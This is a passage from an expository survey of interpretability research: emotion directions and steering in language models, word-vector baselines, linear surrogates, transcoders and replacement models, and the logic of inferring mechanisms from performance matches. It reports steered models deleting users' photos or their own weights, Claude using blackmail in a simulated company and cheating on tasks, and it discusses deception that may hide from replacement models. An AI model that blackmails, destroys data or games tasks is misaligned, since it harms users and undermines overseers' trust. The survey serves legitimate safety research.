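Sofroniew and colleagues wanted directions for emotions, not for emotion words, so they told Claude not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms in its stories. The stories can still contain words that usually appear near the emotion's name. Barenholtz points to their sample story for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Words for such troubles often occur near "desperate", so their vectors are similar to the vector for "desperate". Averaging the vectors of the story's words therefore gives a vector that leans towards "desperate", even though the story never uses the word.

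The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from an independent replication, in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote stories about 12 emotions under the same prompt. On topics not used to compute the directions, word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the correct emotion in 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even a direction made from the emotion's name alone reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

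Leaving out emotion words makes little difference in ordinary writing either. On Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, AUC fell by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

These results show that word associations are enough to decode an emotion from stories that don't name it. We can't tell from them how close word vectors come to Claude's performance, because the stories differ and Barenholtz doesn't report any language model's score on the replicated stories.

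Hollowell made a closer comparison within one model, Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 newly generated stories. The table shows how well the two main dimensions of the emotion directions matched human ratings in the model's static token embeddings and about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

| Human rating | Token embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

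Much of the ordering by pleasantness is present before any processing, but the ordering by arousal is not. However, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate dimension only with all 171 emotions and only in the later layers.

### When the wording stays nearly the same

An averaged word vector depends only on which words a text contains. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios that changed one quantity and almost none of the wording, and Barenholtz says that averaged word vectors cannot test these scenarios. In an invented example, "I took 2 tablets" and "I took 40 tablets" differ only in the number, so their averaged vectors would be almost the same. If a fear direction responds much more strongly to the second sentence, the model has probably combined the number with the thing being counted.

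Tagliabue and colleagues compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with ones in which the user describes their own suffering. The pain direction scored 1.03 standard deviations higher for mistreatment, averaged over the 25 models. In four sets of word vectors, the difference was between −0.44 and 0.30. The two kinds of conversation had different content, so the researchers then rewrote 60 hostile messages to target the user instead of the model. For example, "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot".

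| Type of message | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Denial of personhood | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Rude criticism | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of message, and fear scores fell by only about 0.2. The pain direction therefore responds to more than hostile vocabulary, but it might track harm to whoever speaks next rather than harm to the model in particular. With the roles swapped, so that the assistant made the hostile remarks and the user was about to reply, the direction still scored those remarks higher than descriptions of suffering. It also did so when the model played a nurse or a talking teapot.

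In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found a less consistent pattern using 20 insults and threats whose wording stayed the same whether the target was the assistant, a coworker or the user. In 15 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers, mostly early ones, the pain direction responded most when the assistant was the target. In the late layers of all three models tested, it responded more to harm aimed at other people.

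### Adding the direction to a running model

Steering is a causal intervention in which researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations that one layer passes to the next:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and c sets the strength. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, the continuations from all 25 models shifted from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure.

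They then asked a steered Qwen 2.5 32B to choose between two buttons with written descriptions. They had fine-tuned this model to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. For comparison, they also steered it with random, fear and sadness directions of the same length. The table shows how often the model chose the first button.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
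| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Ferrara repeated the choice between photos and a lamp. The model deleted the photos in 83% of trials with the fine-tuning and 80% without it, so the effect does not depend on the fine-tuning. With the sadness direction, it deleted them in 16% of trials with the fine-tuning and 29% without it.

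Goldenberg and Gross report a comparable result for Claude. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening its "desperate" direction and suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

As with the place probes, the word-vector baseline weakens the decoding results, because only the language models' advantage over it is evidence of more than word associations. It doesn't weaken the steering results, because GloVe does not choose between buttons, and so we can't use its AUC to estimate how often a model without a concept of pain would delete the photos when steered. Steering with the pain direction should be compared with steering with other directions in the same model, and pain had a far larger effect than any of them on the choice between photos and a lamp.

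Adding a direction to a model's activations could change its behaviour even if the direction consists largely of word associations. Researchers could test whether this is true of the pain direction by splitting it into a part that word vectors predict and a remainder, as Barenholtz did with the activations for place names, and steering with each part separately.

### What steering leaves open

The button choices do not show that the steered model wants to cause harm or escape pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked it which button was better and which was worse, it answered both questions with the harmful one on 52% of prompts. It chose a free button described as relieving its pain 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. Halving the steering strength left most choices close to normal, and raising it by half made them depend on which button came first.

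A direction can also affect a model's behavior for a reason other than the emotion it is named after. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the "desperate" direction may represent a situation that people often describe in emotional language, such as having few options left. According to Peiris, adding this direction made Claude cheat on tasks more often without making its text sound desperate. That result fits the suggestion, but a model could also act on an emotion that it doesn't express.

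Steering also doesn't show that a model uses the direction in normal operation. In conversations where users insulted or dismissed the model, the pain direction was active, yet in 560 first choices the unsteered model never chose the button that deleted the photos. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the direction, 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile messages much as before. They caution that the models had shown little distress before the removal, so there was little to change.

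*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) found a small measurable effect from removing emotion directions from a model's activations. Probes using only the scores on eight emotion directions correctly classified 89% of tweets as positive or negative in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 91% in one with 3 billion. Removing those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of matched size. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple tests.

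## Linear fits and simplified copies of a trained network

BagNets and static word vectors are trained independently of the models they are compared with. Fitted surrogates and simplified copies are derived from the original model and designed to imitate it, so they usually match it closely. But they can still miss whatever made the original more accurate than a simple model, and they can stop matching it when the inputs change.

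### Fidelity and accuracy in linear fits

Eshbaugh measured how close a network is to linear using a linearity score, the R² of the linear formula that best fits the network's predictions. Eshbaugh calculated it as for the place probes, but used the network's predictions instead of the true values. A score of 1 means the network's output is exactly linear in its inputs.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from a wavy curve, y = x sin(x). The network fitted the curve closely, with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was about zero. The network that predicted medical insurance costs had a linearity score of 0.92, but its linear surrogate predicted the actual costs less accurately than either of the other models.

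| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

No linear surrogate could have reproduced the network's advantage of 0.09, because the linear model trained on the actual costs is already about the best linear predictor of them. More surprisingly, the surrogate did much worse than that model. A surrogate inherits any linear trend in the network's errors. For instance, if the network increasingly overestimated costs with age, the surrogate would too, while a model trained on the actual costs would not.

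The gap of 0.11 between the two linear models is suspiciously large, though. If Eshbaugh had fitted and tested all three models on the same data, the gap would equal the share of the variation in costs that a linear correction could remove from the network's errors. Those errors make up only 0.13 of the variation, so the correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A network trained to minimise its errors is unlikely to leave so much that a linear correction could remove, so some of the gap may come from the fitting procedure or from chance differences between the training and test data.

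Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the two ends. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and a negative difference means the surrogate was more accurate than the network.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
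| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

The surrogate was equally faithful to the network in the middle and at the top of the range. But it was much less accurate than the network in the middle, and more accurate at the top because the network's predictions there had become so poor. A researcher therefore can't use fidelity to decide which of the two models to trust on unfamiliar inputs.

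### How much of a network's performance a simpler classifier accounts for

The linearity score counts agreement on wrong predictions as much as agreement on right ones. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, wanted to know how much of a network's success a simpler classifier accounts for. They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the simpler classifier's answer. Their measure, the performance correlation, is

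μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is the information the network's answer gives about the label. I(F; Y | L) is the information the network's answer still adds for someone who already has the simpler classifier's answer. If I(F; Y | L) is zero, the simpler classifier accounts for all of the network's performance.

For example, suppose that the cow and camel models are both 90% accurate, that half the pictures show cows, and that the errors the models share and the errors they don't are each split equally between cows and camels. Each model's answer then gives 0.53 bits about the label, out of a possible 1 bit.

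| Errors in common (of 10 each) | Information the second model adds | Share of its performance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 7 | 0.05 bits | 91% |
| 1 | 0.21 bits | 60% |
| 0 | 0.27 bits | 49% |

When the two models have one error in common, their errors are unrelated, yet each model accounts for 60% of the other's performance because both are usually right. Such a percentage therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. Nakkiran and colleagues used a random classifier whose predictions give as much information about the label as the simpler model's do.

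In one of several two-class tasks, a network learned to tell five kinds of small photograph from five other kinds. When the network first performed as well as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance, compared with 31% for the random classifier. The network later became much more accurate, but μ, the amount of its performance that the linear classifier accounted for, stayed close to the linear classifier's performance even after the network had fitted every training example, so the network had kept what it shared with the linear classifier and added to it.

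The same happened with somewhat larger surrogates. The researchers trained networks with two, four and six layers on the answers of an 18-layer network with over 90% accuracy. Each smaller network accounted for nearly all of the large network's performance up to some point in training and then levelled off, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. When the large network first matched the six-layer one, the share was 72%, compared with 40% for a random classifier.

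The 80% may be slightly inflated, because many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task and the researchers chose the one that best fitted the network. But they chose one classifier for all the pictures, which leaves far less room for a chance match than Nguyen's choice of a new n-gram rule for every token.

Nakkiran and colleagues' result concerns the early network's answers on pictures like those in training. They don't claim that the network is linear inside, or even that it draws a simple boundary between the classes. Their result matches that of Nguyen and Michaelov, who found that simple n-gram statistics describe language models' predictions best early in training. In both cases, a surrogate that describes a half-trained network well leaves out much of what the finished one does.

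### A network that matches brackets

Friedman and colleagues tested their simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs. The originals were two-layer Transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, with at most ten open at once. The test was to predict the type of a closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

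The training strings contained only some of the possible structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `( [ ] )` and `{ ( ) }` share a structure. The trained networks were perfect on familiar structures with new combinations of bracket types, nearly perfect on unfamiliar structures, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

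Their internals resembled a method that other researchers had written by hand. The first layer works out the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close next. Take the string `( [ { [ ]`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
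| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The depth after the fifth bracket is 3. The most recent opening bracket at depth 3 is the `{` in position 3, so the next closing bracket must be `}`.

The second layer finds the right position by computing a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier one. It attends most to the position whose key best matches the query. Friedman and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation among the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. A simplified copy of the model that kept only four of these directions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures.

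On unfamiliar structures, the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost all correct. A researcher who tested only familiar structures would miss this difference and might conclude that the network matches brackets with four numbers per position. Clustering the keys and queries gave the same pattern. Familiar structures tended to be short, but the copies also made errors on unfamiliar structures of at most 32 brackets.

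The copies' errors suggest what they had lost. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries records whether the depth is odd or even. In the string above, a copy with only that information could rule out both square brackets, which open at depths 2 and 4. It could not use depth to choose between `(` at depth 1 and `{` at depth 3, and if it attended to `(`, it would predict `)`. The real copies retained more information but made similar errors. They generally attended to a position an even number of places before the right one. Friedman and colleagues infer that the copies captured coarse features of depth but lost the finer distinctions that the original uses on new structures.

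A copy with eight directions also differed from the original on deeply nested strings, doing poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The researchers had chosen the directions using strings no more than ten deep, so they may have discarded directions that matter only beyond that depth. Including deeper strings in the sample might help, but the method would still miss features that matter but vary little, because it keeps the directions that vary most.

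A copy that put all its attention on the highest-scoring position was instead slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, though it matched the original closely on familiar and unfamiliar structures. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread so much over others that it still predicted the wrong type. The copy avoided this error because it ignored the other brackets. Predictions based on this copy would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on deep nesting, whereas predictions based on the copies with fewer directions would underestimate it.

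### Simplified attention in code completion

The bracket networks are tiny, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer Transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, and simplified one of the 16 attention heads at a time. They counted how often the simplified copy made the same prediction as the original on the characters that the original got right.

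Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the next bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for closing brackets and names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords such as "return".

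One head accounted for much of the trouble with repeated names. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next. Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar n-gram pattern in Transformers trained on artificial languages. Copying a name requires attention to exactly the right place, so a small loss of detail can change the answer, whereas a keyword usually has several clues nearby.

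Simplified copies don't always do worse on unfamiliar inputs. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, they did as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, and only slightly worse on longer instructions.

### Replacement models

Researchers now make simplified copies of large language models to read the steps behind an answer. Besides attention, a Transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Single units in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network with many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to Copenhagen and another to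 words that begin an acronym. They call the result a replacement model.

Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If y is the original MLP output at some layer and ŷ is the transcoder's version, training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + c × (penalty for active features)

The sum runs over all layers, so the transcoder has to match the original model at every layer, which is stricter than matching only its final answer. The coefficient c sets how strongly training favours having few active features.

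The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This is low for a copy that kept the original's other parts, but to exclude easy cases, the researchers used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the figure comes from a small model and short texts and covers only the top token.

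Later studies report closer matches, but with other models and easier tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse features to account for the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. The comparison covers 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's own text.

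| Model | Same top token as the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8% |
| Base model's MLPs, other parts from the reasoning model | 71.5% |
| Sparse features, fewest active | 86.4% |
| Sparse features, most active | 90.8% |
| Base model with ordinary fine-tuning of its MLPs | 91.5% |

The base model already agrees on 60.8% of tokens, many of which are easy to predict, so only the increase above that can be attributed to the features. The features come within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning.

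A simplified copy can closely match the original network even if people's explanations of its features capture little of what those features do. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes an attempt to replace transcoder features with written explanations. A second language model used each explanation to predict how active the feature would be, and the researchers put these predictions into the original network. When they did this for every feature, the network predicted text about as badly as if they had set the MLP's output to zero.

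### An exact match by construction

Matching only half of the original's top tokens is not enough for studying individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt. They fix the attention weights at their values in the original and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, which makes the copy's output on that prompt identical to the original's. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models take the same steps.

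Ameisen and colleagues used a simplified copy of a trained network to predict how strongly one feature influences another. They then switched off the first feature in the original network and measured the change in the second. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The copy therefore predicts a feature's immediate effects fairly well, but is poor at predicting its effects much later in the network.

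*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate for answering a chosen set of questions, including questions about what would happen after an intervention. A corrected copy perfectly reproduces the original's output on the prompt it was corrected for, but it is less accurate for answering other questions.

Matching a model's activations does not guarantee matching its outputs either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes tests in which sparse versions replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers. When the training left out a part meant to make the sparse and original layers work together, the activations stayed close to the original's, but the mixed models' outputs moved substantially further from the original's.

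### How a copy can take different steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the original's mechanism is known exactly. The original takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs, treating each number separately. One unit handles positive values and another handles negative ones:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists found the same solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature for that list alone. The original model has no such feature, but the penalty on active features favors this shortcut because one feature can replace three.

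Both models give the right output for the repeated list, and a small change to the input separates them. Suppose that the transcoder handles the first three places with a single feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and copies its value to all three outputs. (The formula is invented, and simpler than what the transcoder learned.)

| First three inputs | Original's outputs | Shortcut's outputs |
|---|---|---|
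| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Changing the first number should affect only the first output, but with the shortcut it changes all three. Olah corrected the transcoder by also penalising it during training for responding differently from the original to small changes in the input, and the shortcut disappeared. Olah presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in real language models, where each unit helps represent many features.

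Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Suppose a language model identifies a city's country in an early layer and uses the country to find the currency in a later layer. A cross-layer feature for the city can contribute directly to the later layer, so the copy could go straight from "Copenhagen" to "krone" without a feature for Denmark. The output would be the same, but a researcher would conclude that the model had memorised each city's currency.

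*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests a cross-layer transcoder on a small logic network whose steps are known. The transcoder turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and transcoders confined to single layers sometimes suggested very different explanations of the same behaviour. The true steps in these models are unknown, so nobody can be sure which explanation was wrong.

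Ameisen and colleagues had recognised the risk. Their cross-layer copies have shorter chains of features from input to output, averaging 2.3 steps in one example, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. Much of the difference comes from merging features that repeat in successive layers, which makes the copy easier to read. But in a prompt about capitals and countries, the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer version did not. If the original network does this too, the shorter chain is misleading.

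### What such copies are good for

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement. It also gives a good reason to use one, which is that researchers can test the resulting hypotheses on the original model. They can take a feature from the replacement, change the corresponding activations in the original, and observe what the original does. If the replacement had misrepresented the original's steps, the predicted effects would tend not to appear.

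Ameisen and colleagues use their copies this way, and it has worked reasonably well. In the cases they studied, changing features in the original usually had the expected kind of effect. They call these checks coarse because they often changed several features together and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Copies that match the original layer by layer also have less freedom to differ from it than a surrogate fitted only to its final answers. Olah compares this to sorting programs: if two programs' memory had to match after every step, they could hardly use different methods.

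Few other tasks allow as thorough a check of features as arithmetic, where researchers can run a model on every sum of two small numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues found features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feed features for answers ending in 5. They also found that they had mislabelled some features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text.

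The copies are much weaker evidence that the original lacks something. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The copy showed that the answer "B" came from a feature active on the right option, but not how the model had picked out that option. That step lay in the attention weights, which the method takes from the original without explaining them. In another case, the model was given a request for malicious software, with the request written in scrambled letters. The transcoder reproduced almost none of the original's activity at the scrambled words. The original refused the request, but the copy did not show how the original had recognised it.

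Barez and colleagues apply this to safety checks. If researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and find none, they learn only that the replacement lacks one. The original may deceive by steps that the replacement merges, skips or leaves in its errors. Some of these gaps may close as transcoders improve, and Barez and colleagues suggest training replacements to respond to interventions as the original does, an idea from research on causal abstraction. Until then, researchers can test a mechanism they find in the replacement, because it predicts how the original will respond to an intervention, but finding no mechanism gives them no particular intervention to try.

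## What a match proves and what it only makes more likely

A performance match can settle what a task requires but not, by itself, how the original model works. Researchers use matches to argue about four claims: that the task requires some mechanism X, that the original's success is evidence that it has X, that the original uses X, and that the original works the same way as the simpler model. The same pair of scores supports some of these arguments better than others.

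### What the task requires

The argument against "the task requires X" is short:

1. The surrogate performs the task as well as the original.
2. The surrogate lacks X.
3. Therefore, a model can perform the task this well without X.

If a simpler model without X matches the original's performance on a task, this proves that the task doesn't require X. "The task requires X" is a claim about every possible model, so a single counterexample refutes it, even if it barely resembles the original. For instance, the bigram model's success on English questions showed that the test didn't require grammar.

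Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, such as the claim that the surrogate lacks X. Whether that claim is true depends on how X is defined. For example, BagNet-33's patches are large enough to contain small shapes, so its score doesn't show that a model can classify ImageNet without any shape information.

The scores must also be equal. BagNet-33 scored lower than ResNet-50, so its result doesn't show whether ResNet-50's accuracy requires long-range relations. Small tests can miss a difference, because a score of 90% on 1,000 pictures has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

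Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the task as tested. Someone who says that forming questions requires grammar probably means questions in general, including the types on which the bigram model failed.

### What success is evidence of

Before anyone builds a surrogate, the case for X often looks like this:

1. The original succeeds at the task.
2. A model without X would be very unlikely to succeed.
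3. Therefore, the original probably has X.

A match undermines the second premise. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the original has X, and believes that a network with X would succeed 95% of the time and a network without it 5% of the time. The original's success then raises the probability of X to 95%. If a surrogate without X also succeeds, and the researcher raises the 5% estimate to 80%, the original's success raises the probability of X from 50% to only 54%.

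The match removes nearly all the support that the original model's success gave to X, so the researcher's confidence in X returns to near 50%. The match isn't evidence against X, and any other evidence for X still stands.

How much the match weakens the second premise is a matter of judgement. Researchers build the surrogate so that it can't use X, so its performance doesn't show how often a network free to use X would work without it.

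### What the original uses

Some researchers go further and argue that the original doesn't use X:

1. A surrogate without X performs the task as well as the original.
2. Therefore, the task does not require X.
3. Therefore, the original does not use X.

The step from 2 to 3 is invalid without the extra premise that a network uses only what its task requires, and that premise has clear counterexamples. Sun and Toneva hand-coded some networks to sort a list of numbers and others to look for duplicates, and both kinds solved the task. The duplicate-finders show that the task doesn't require sorting, so by this argument the sorting networks don't sort, even though they were coded to. The same argument also wrongly implies that the duplicate-finders don't look for duplicates, since the sorting networks solve the task without doing so.

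Trained networks also provide counterexamples to the idea that models with equal performance must work the same way. For example, the ResNet classified closed contours without depending on the BagNet's cue. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to Jain and Wallace's experiments, which replaced a model's attention weights.

A network can also have X without using it, even when another network with identical outputs lacks X. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies this in deep linear networks, whose layers combine into a single linear formula. Networks that compute the same formula can have different internal representations, which affect what a linear probe finds. In an invented example, two networks receive the numbers x₁ and x₂ and output x₁. The first keeps both numbers in its middle layer and gives x₂ zero weight in the output, while the second drops x₂ before the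 middle layer. A probe of the middle layer can read x₂ only in the first network.

### Whether the original works as the surrogate does

The most ambitious argument turns the match into a positive account of the original:

1. If the original worked as the surrogate does, the two would score about equally.
2. They score about equally.
3. Therefore, the original works as the surrogate does.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The first premise is that models with the same mechanism would get equal scores, which doesn't rule out other causes of equal scores. If the premise were reversed, so that models with equal scores must work the same way, the argument would be valid, but the premise would be false.

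Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this pattern in research that compares neural networks with people, where the brain is the original and the network is the surrogate. Researchers observe that a network's outputs or activations correlate with human behaviour or brain scans, and conclude that the network does what people do. Guest and Martin reply that the inference should run the other way, from the premise that a network does what people do to the prediction that it will correlate with the human data.

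Very different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For example, two mantelpiece clocks can look identical and show the same time, although one contains clockwork and the other a chip. Taking the digital clock apart reveals nothing about the gears in the other.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, extend the criticism to attempts to reverse-engineer the mind by building networks that correlate with it. They compare this to European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain, where success meant producing a substance with the same properties. Their history includes bone china, which Josiah Spode developed in 1794 using ash from cattle bones. It was white and translucent, as buyers wanted, but its ingredients would have been a poor guide to those used in Jingdezhen.

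Many of the researchers Guest and Martin quote write that a match "suggests" a shared mechanism or that a network "may" resemble the brain. Guest and Martin think such wording can still mislead readers, but they acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. Such an inference can be reasonable if researchers have good candidate explanations to choose from, though Guest and Martin doubt that this field has them yet. Their criticism therefore shows that a match doesn't prove a shared mechanism, but it doesn't rule out treating a match as evidence for one.

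### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about whether a theory that matched people's behaviour completely would reveal the mechanism behind it. People often report turning or scanning pictures in their minds. Some psychologists thought that the mind stores something like a picture, and others that it stores propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural experiments could not decide between them, because either kind of theory can predict the same behaviour as the other if its processes are changed to make up for the difference in what is stored.

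In Anderson's scheme, a theory has a set of internal representations and three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into a representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. With a single transformation, the response to a stimulus s is D(T(E(s))). Let f translate every picture into a proposition, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A propositional theory can then mimic the picture theory with these processes, where p is any proposition:

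E\*(s) = f(E(s))

T\*(p) = f(T(f⁻¹(p)))

D\*(p) = D(f⁻¹(p))

At each step, the mimic turns its proposition back into a picture, does what the picture theory does, and translates the result into a proposition. The translations cancel out, so D\*(T\*(E\*(s))) = D(T(E(s))) for every stimulus s.

The construction works only if the translation is one-to-one, so that no two pictures become the same proposition, and can be computed in reverse. The two theories must also encode each stimulus as corresponding representations, which Anderson calls preserving internal distinctions. For response times to match as well, he assumes that the mimic works fast enough to fit the extra translations into the time of each original step.

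In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. The angles in the table are invented.

| Stage | Picture theory | Propositional theory |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | A grid of filled and empty squares | A list of lines, lengths and angles, with a tilt of 60° |
| Each step | Rotate the grid by 10° | Subtract 10° from the tilt |
| Steps until upright | 6 | 6 |
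| Decision | Compare with a stored grid | Compare with a stored list |

Both theories predict slower answers for more tilted letters. Under the formal recipe, the propositional theory would require redrawing the letter, rotating it and describing it again at every step, but subtracting from the tilt has the same effect. So the mimic can be much simpler than the recipe that guarantees its existence. Anderson described his demonstration as an existence proof and said that it does not show which theory is simpler.

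Anderson also anticipated some objections, including that a theory that predicted a result deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. He replied that predictions come from a representation together with its processes, so a success supports the combination and not the representation alone. He still thought theories could be tested, because an experiment that refutes one theory also refutes all its exact mimics. He thought considerations of simplicity might show whether the mind uses one code or two, but that only decisive physiological data could show whether a code is pictorial or propositional.

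### Replies to Anderson

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth accused Anderson of five fallacies and argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. One alleged fallacy was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. Hayes-Roth also maintained that different representations can make performance qualitatively different.

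Hayes-Roth's objection is particularly relevant to surrogate models because most of them break Anderson's condition by design. For example, an average of word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and no later process can recover the order. If the original model responds differently to the two sentences, the surrogate cannot match it on both. More generally, a surrogate that discards information can match the original on one test, but if that information affects the original's output, the two will differ on some input. Anderson's theorem therefore doesn't prevent researchers from ruling out such a surrogate by behaviour alone.

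Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions, replied to Anderson in 1979 and restated his view in a later talk. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two theories weakly equivalent if they describe mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence also requires the same steps. He imagines two theories that predict the same response times, the first using an equation added for the purpose and the second using the number of operations. He says that psychologists would rightly prefer the second. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded evidence about relative complexity as the main way to choose between programs with the same behaviour.

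This is a good argument against a mimic whose speed has been adjusted to fit, but it doesn't help with the tilted letter, where both theories take six steps without adjustment. *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (Gamboa, 2023) describes two models of decision-making from current psychology. In one, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In the other, the mind predicts what it would observe under each option and updates its beliefs by Bayesian inference. Under certain assumptions, researchers can translate the settings of either model into settings of the other that predict the same choices and the same distribution of response times. Timing is even less useful for an ordinary image classifier, because it runs every picture through the same layers.

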